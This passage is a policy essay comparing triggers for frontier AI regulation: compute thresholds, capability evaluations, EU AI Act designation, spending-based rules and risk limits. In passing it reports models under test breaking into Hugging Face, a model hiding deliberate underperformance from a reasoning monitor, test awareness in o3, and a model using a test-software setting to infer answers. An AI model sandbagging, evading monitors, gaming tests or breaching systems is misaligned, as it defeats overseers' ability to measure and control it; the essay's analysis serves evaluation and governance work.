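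Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how these numbers would grow in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

| Threshold | Forecast by Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
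| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The ranges in the first two rows are 90% intervals, and the figures in the last row are median forecasts. Interpolating between Epoch AI's count and the middle of the forecast gives about 65 models above 10^25 now. This estimate is rough because it assumes steady growth and a starting count of exactly 30.

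Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would roughly double the number of covered models by the end of 2028. The increase could be larger if other companies have become as efficient as Anthropic says it has. More of their new models than Kumar and Manning expected would then fall between the two thresholds, and fewer would be above 10^26.

The forecast partly supports Sacks, because the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year. A moving threshold would keep that number steady, but it would gradually stop covering models that are no less dangerous than before. If the largest run so far took 10^27 FLOP, for example, the moving threshold would already be at 10^26 and leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

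Improvements in algorithms push the other way. Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023. If efficiency has tripled each year since then, a developer in October 2026 could reach the level of ability that 10^26 stood for with

C ≈ 10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

On that assumption, Anthropic's proposal would put the threshold where it should have been in late 2025, which would not quite restore the coverage that the order's drafters chose.

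### Missed models, needless tests and revenue

The effect of a tenfold cut in the threshold depends on how many of the newly covered models are dangerous. Suppose 100 models fall between the two thresholds, 10 of them are dangerous, and evaluators would recognise those 10. Suppose also that small developers made 30 of the 100 models, including 3 of the dangerous ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
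|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 90 |
| 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | 3 | 63 |

If each evaluation cost $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, testing all 100 models would cost $100 million, or $10 million for each of the ten dangerous models found. That would be worthwhile if finding each one lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster by at least one percentage point, even without counting deaths and injuries. If only one of the 100 models were dangerous, finding it would have to lower the chance by ten points. Weak evaluations would make the lower threshold less worthwhile, because companies would pay the same amount but evaluators would miss some of the dangerous models.

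Limiting the rule to large developers does not make the filter more accurate in this example, because the lower threshold covers nine harmless models for every dangerous one either way. The limit saves small developers money but leaves out three of the ten dangerous models. It would improve accuracy only if small companies' models were less dangerous than large companies' models trained with the same compute. Results for Chinese open-weight models, which come from companies much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, give little reason to assume they are.

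California made this compromise in 2025. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue condition to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small startups, and legislators later raised the figure to $500 million. According to the committee, a company that crosses the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold must still publish a high-level transparency report. A federal law could divide duties the same way at 10^25. Small developers might then run a few cheap tests, and regulators would at least learn that their models existed.

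Revenue is also a poor guide to what a company can afford to train. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's startup, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. At the rental price assumed above, that would pay for about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, 20 times the American threshold. A revenue condition would exempt such a company from the heavier duties until it began selling something. Legislators could close this gap by also counting the money a company has raised or what it has spent on training.

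Even without a revenue condition, a threshold of 10^25 would miss some capable open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and perhaps GLM-5.2. Anthropic's proposal would therefore mainly extend coverage to models from leading companies that train efficiently, and much less to the open-weight models that follow them.

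## Capability evaluations and other triggers

A capability evaluation directly tests what a model can do, which training compute only suggests. AI companies already rely on such tests to choose safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry group that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, describes capability thresholds as the most common kind of threshold in companies' safety policies.

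### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

To set a capability threshold, a company starts with a threat scenario that describes who might attack, what harm they could do and which step they can't yet manage. Evaluators can't stage the attack, so they choose a test that stands in for the difficult step. The company then sets the test result at which it will treat a model as dangerous and decides what safeguards such a model must have.

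OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows this sequence for biology. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The company thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles, so it tests how well a model can find and fix problems in laboratory work. It based the pass marks on human experts' scores on the same questions.

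| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column gives an upper estimate by counting refusals as correct, because OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some questions that it might otherwise answer correctly. By this estimate, Astra passes three of the four tests, including the third, which it would fail if refusals did not count as correct. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and a separate access programme for vetted research organisations.

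The tests have precise pass marks, but it is uncertain how well they measure the threat. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with access to models that beat virologists on written questions completed the practical work no more often than novices without access. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its classification.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's highest level is Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The threat scenarios behind this threshold include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international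 finance that costs billions of dollars.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. After more tests, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, making it the first model to get that label. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was only classified as High.

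| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, four attempts each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| OpenAI's own test of breaking out of isolated software environments and related systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

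Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests. OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a goal and standard tools but no hints. After 29 hours, it had compromised a copy of a widely used web browser that lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it compromised the official version. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

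OpenAI published numerical pass marks for biology but none for cybersecurity, so the classification depended on judging whether these results counted as success against "many hardened" systems. The evidence was mixed. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "hardened" than OpenAI's experts did. Another company with the same results could reasonably have classified Astra as High and released it under weaker safeguards.

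OpenAI's own leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public release, after a recommendation from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The release began on 3 September. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to verified defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, and to apply stricter limits than usual to accounts it considered risky.

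The access limits greatly reduce what users can do. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involve showing a flaw can be exploited, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. On tasks that imitate an attacker to test a client's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests. These figures come from OpenAI's tests and don't measure how long a determined attacker would take to get past the limits.

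Training compute played no part in the classification. Later in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, and GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and most cost-efficient model. It treated both as High in cybersecurity and biology. A capability threshold can cover cheap models like these no matter how little compute their training used.

### The limits of evaluations

Evaluators can test a model only after it has been at least partly trained. By the time OpenAI had its first worrying results, it had already trained a model with the abilities in question. That is too late for dangers that arise inside the company, such as the July incident in which models under test broke into Hugging Face. Developers can reduce the delay by testing saved versions during training and acting on early results. More than three weeks before it reached a final classification of Astra, OpenAI paused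 work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It also held back a large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and the early results on Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. But a company can estimate compute before training begins, which is earlier than it can run any test of the model.

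Weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI describes its evaluation results as a lower bound because better prompts, further fine-tuning, longer attempts or different supporting software might reveal more capability. Evaluators can respond by using larger budgets and testing versions of the model that do not refuse requests. They can also set the threshold for safeguards below the level of capability they consider dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends such safety margins because both the tests and the estimates of harm are uncertain. Wider margins miss fewer dangerous models but impose safeguards on more harmless ones.

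A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, though it will not necessarily fail on purpose. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported in 2025 that the share of test runs in which a version of o3 wrote that it might be undergoing a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its reinforcement learning. The true share could be higher, because the model may have recognised some tests without writing so.

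OpenAI tested whether it would notice deliberate failure by telling its models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra cut their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told them to hide this from a second model that read their written reasoning. This monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. The results show that Astra can hide its ability, but they don't show that it did so in the tests that determined its classification.

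High scores in tests of real tasks are stronger evidence than low scores, provided the evaluators have ruled out cheating, because a model can fail on purpose but can't fake a task such as breaking into a hardened browser. This gives more reason to trust Astra's Critical classification in cybersecurity than the conclusion that it is below Critical in biology, which depends on low scores. Evaluators can partly address deliberate failure by fine-tuning a model to do its best on the task, or by checking whether its score is oddly low compared with related skills. Training compute has an advantage here, because a model's behavior during a test can't change how much compute its developer used.

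Tests also become too easy. OpenAI retired two of the cyber tests it had used for its High threshold because recent models solve almost everything in them, and it may retire two of the four biology tests in the table above. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. Astra may have relied partly on memory, since in one task it failed with the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different known flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than Sol.

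New tests solve this problem for a while but make it harder to compare models over time. An old test can still show that a model has passed the lower threshold, even if it can't show by how much. Some tests also turn out to be faulty. In one biology test that OpenAI is retiring, some versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

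Developers mostly define the thresholds, choose the tests and interpret the results themselves, even though a finding of danger can delay a product worth billions of dollars. OpenAI's classification of Astra went against its short-term commercial interest, but that doesn't guarantee that later decisions will be as strict. Outside testers can help if companies give them enough access and time. Before release, the UK's AISI examined how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it did not finish the part that involved long tasks with tools.

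The EU has started to work on this problem. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

An evaluation measures a model as it is on the day of the test, but anyone with an open-weight model can later remove its refusals, fine-tune it for attacks or connect it to better tools. Before release, developers can test a version without refusals, as OpenAI does for its hardest biology tests, and a version deliberately fine-tuned for misuse. These tests give a better estimate of what an attacker could do with the model soon after release. They can't account for methods that someone invents a year later, when the developer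 can no longer withdraw the model.

### The EU's mix of compute and capability

The EU AI Act combines compute and capability thresholds. The legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. On a plain reading of Article 51, a model below that threshold also counts as a systemic risk if evaluations show that it has such capabilities. In practice, compute alerts providers and regulators to these models, because nobody has set an equally clear line for evaluation results.

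A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to show that the model's "specific characteristics" mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the classification stands. This procedure lets developers of large but harmless models avoid the classification and gives them a reason to run good evaluations. It also rewards low scores, so the Commission has to consider whether a provider really tried to get the best performance from its model.

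To catch dangerous models that took less compute, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
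- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the European market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of such criteria, so no single criterion determines the outcome. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

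The Commission does not appear to have designated any model in this way by December 2026. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should become public. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and that the scientific panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting.

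Designation has two weaknesses even if the Commission uses it actively. The Commission will often learn about a small developer's model only after release, and if the model is open-weight, people will already have copies. The legal standard also rises as the most advanced models improve. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as potentially able to help a novice make a weapon, but it might not qualify for designation if newer models are far better.

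Unlike California's technology department, the European Commission can also change the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators through secondary legislation. If good evaluations become available, the EU can therefore give them a larger role without rewriting the whole Act.

### Benchmark scores, users and companies

A regulator could also use a general capability index as a trigger. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a threshold of 140 would have covered OpenAI's o3 and excluded the weaker GPT-4.5. A fixed score also represents a more stable level of capability than a fixed amount of compute, because a model that scores 140 next year should be about as capable as one that scores 140 now.

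But a general score can hide large differences between subjects. Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at cyber tasks, yet the two scored almost the same, 0.528 and 0.529, on a test of predicting how changes to a harmless virus shell affect its assembly. An index that averaged many subjects would not show this, and could also fail to flag a specialised model that was dangerous in only one of them. Developers can also train models to do well on the benchmarks, and a model can't be scored until it exists.

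For some harms, the number of people a service reaches matters more than the model's skill. The EU already uses the number of users as a trigger in its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that is separate from the AI Act. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function.

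OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, including independent audits and an assessment of risks to elections and public security. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can also investigate the systems behind ChatGPT. These duties cover a popular chatbot's possible influence on its own users, which is close to what the persuasion experiments measured.

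A trigger based on user numbers does little about someone who generates propaganda on a private computer and posts it elsewhere. The Russian network behind DC Weekly needed only one account with a language model, and its readers never used the model. A service also has to become popular before it reaches the threshold. A new model that is very good at hacking might have only a few hundred users, some of them criminals.

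Another approach is to regulate companies instead of models, as Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan advocate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that the risks come from everything a leading developer does, including how it protects its secrets and uses unreleased models, not only from the properties of one trained model. Their proposed trigger is a company's spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. Financial regulators similarly supervise a whole bank instead of approving each loan.

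The Hugging Face breach supports the argument for regulating companies rather than individual models, because it happened during internal testing and involved an unreleased model. A rule for companies could have required OpenAI to secure its test environment regardless of how much compute each model took to train. A trigger based on a company's spending would also cover a well-funded startup with no revenue, which California's heavier duties do not.

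But a spending threshold, like a compute threshold, can miss developers who catch up efficiently. At $2 an hour, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 would have cost about $5.6 million. The company spent much more on staff and earlier experiments, but a developer could produce a strong open-weight model on a yearly budget well below $1 billion. A rule based only on spending would also apply to a large company whose models are all harmless, so regulators would still need tests to decide which models require safeguards.

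### Limits on likelihood and severity

None of these triggers measures harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, examine a more direct approach, which sets a limit on how likely and how severe the expected harm may be. Other industries already do this. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

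A common limit would let regulators compare different kinds of misuse. At present, a company's cyber threshold might allow ten times as much expected harm as its biology threshold without anyone noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable once it has built a profitable model. But the company might instead produce a lower estimate of the risk, which outsiders would find hard to check.

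An invented example shows how uncertain such estimates are. Suppose 10 groups try to make a biological weapon each year and each has a 1% chance of success, which gives an expected 0.1 successes a year. A regulator might forbid any model that would add more than 0.05. If a model multiplies the chance of success by r, it adds

0.1 × (r − 1)

expected successes a year. In the laboratory trial, the estimate of r for the three central tasks was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The best estimate would add 0.032 successes a year, which is within the limit, but the range runs from a reduction of 0.031 to an increase of 0.135. The regulator could not tell whether the model was above the limit, even if it knew the number of groups exactly and laboratory success translated perfectly into weapons.

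Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much harm is tolerable, work out how a model could cause harm, and look for the level of skill that would make the risk too high. Evaluators would then test for that skill. The risk estimate would still be rough, but experts could examine it before anyone had to decide whether to release a particular model.

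Meta has proposed a related approach, which the Frontier Model Forum calls outcome-based thresholds. A company lists outcomes it considers intolerable and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one. If a rival has already released a model with the same ability, the second model does not uniquely enable the scenario, even though it gives attackers another tool, perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

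### A two-stage example with invented numbers

Koessler and colleagues would combine the triggers, using compute as an initial filter and capability as the main reason to require safeguards. The expert group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047 took a similar view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025). It called compute an easy way to identify developers that may need closer scrutiny, and advised combining it with other measures for most purposes.

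Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. A regulator could use a low compute threshold or a high one.

| Training compute | Harmless models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low threshold | 60 | 2 |
| Between the two thresholds | 20 | 4 |
| Above the high threshold | 10 | 4 |

An evaluation costs $1 million, and safeguards cost $5 million per model. Evaluators would recognise every dangerous model except one, which is between the two thresholds, and would wrongly flag one in ten harmless models. If the regulator uses compute alone, every model above the chosen threshold must have safeguards.

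| Rule | Evaluations (of harmless models) | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models given safeguards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compute threshold alone | 0 | 6 | 10 | $70 million |
| Low compute threshold alone | 0 | 2 | 30 | $190 million |
| Evaluate every model | 100 (90) | 1 | 9 | $190 million |
| Low compute threshold, then evaluate | 38 (30) | 3 | 3 | $88 million |

Under the two-stage rule, evaluators test 38 models for $38 million. They find seven of the eight dangerous ones and wrongly flag three harmless ones, so ten models need safeguards, which costs another $50 million. The rule misses three dangerous models, two because they are below the filter and one because the evaluators don't detect it.

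The two-stage rule costs $18 million more than the high threshold alone and catches three additional dangerous models, at $6 million each. Evaluating every model would catch another two for an extra $102 million, or $51 million each. That would be worthwhile if safeguards on each of those two models lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 5.1 percentage points. A regulator could also give the 62 models below the filter a short automated test, and fully evaluate only those with worrying results. At $20,000 each, the tests would cost about $1.2 million.

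The result depends heavily on how good the evaluations are. If evaluators missed half of the eight dangerous models they tested, the two-stage rule would miss six in all and cost $73 million, while the high compute threshold alone would also miss six but cost $70 million. The low threshold can also become a worse filter. If distillation let developers use compute below that threshold to reproduce three of the dangerous models that evaluators would have recognised, the two-stage rule would again miss six, while a regulator who evaluated every model would still miss only one.

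### Which kinds of misuse have good enough tests

Tests for cyberattacks are good enough for the second stage. A computer can often confirm that an attack worked, so evaluators do not have to judge how useful an answer looks. Astra's results and AISI's simulated networks clearly separate the newest models from those a few months older. Evaluators still need agreed pass marks and targets with active human defenders. They also need more tests of people working with a model, because the 2025 espionage campaign showed that a model can help skilled attackers before it can complete an attack alone.

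For biological weapons, the tests can justify precautions but cannot establish how dangerous a model is. Written questions help identify models that know enough to deserve closer study. OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold, which concerns expert-level help with new threats, are more tentative. OpenAI asked 14 outside experts for advice on the pass marks for three of these tests, and it expects to change both the methods and the marks. To measure how much a model helps novices, researchers would need laboratory trials several times larger than the eight-week trial in 2025.

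There is no comparable test for attacks with ordinary explosives. An evaluation good enough for the second stage would have to compare planning with a chatbot against planning with a search engine, and would probably need a way to judge the plans without building anything.

Researchers can measure persuasion quite accurately with thousands of volunteers, but it is hard to choose a threshold for disinformation because small models already write political messages about as persuasively as people do. A high threshold might identify models that persuade unusually well in conversation, but it would not stop a campaign that needed only large amounts of ordinary text. OpenAI's system card classifies Astra's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, but has no category for persuasion. Raman and colleagues, using misinformation as one of their case studies, warn that companies'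 focus on advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities can draw attention away from harms that existing models already cause.

Spearphishing tests are the least useful for deciding which models need safeguards. Trials with real inboxes can measure how many people click, but a threshold that covered the dangerous models would also cover most useful ones, including many that run on a single computer.
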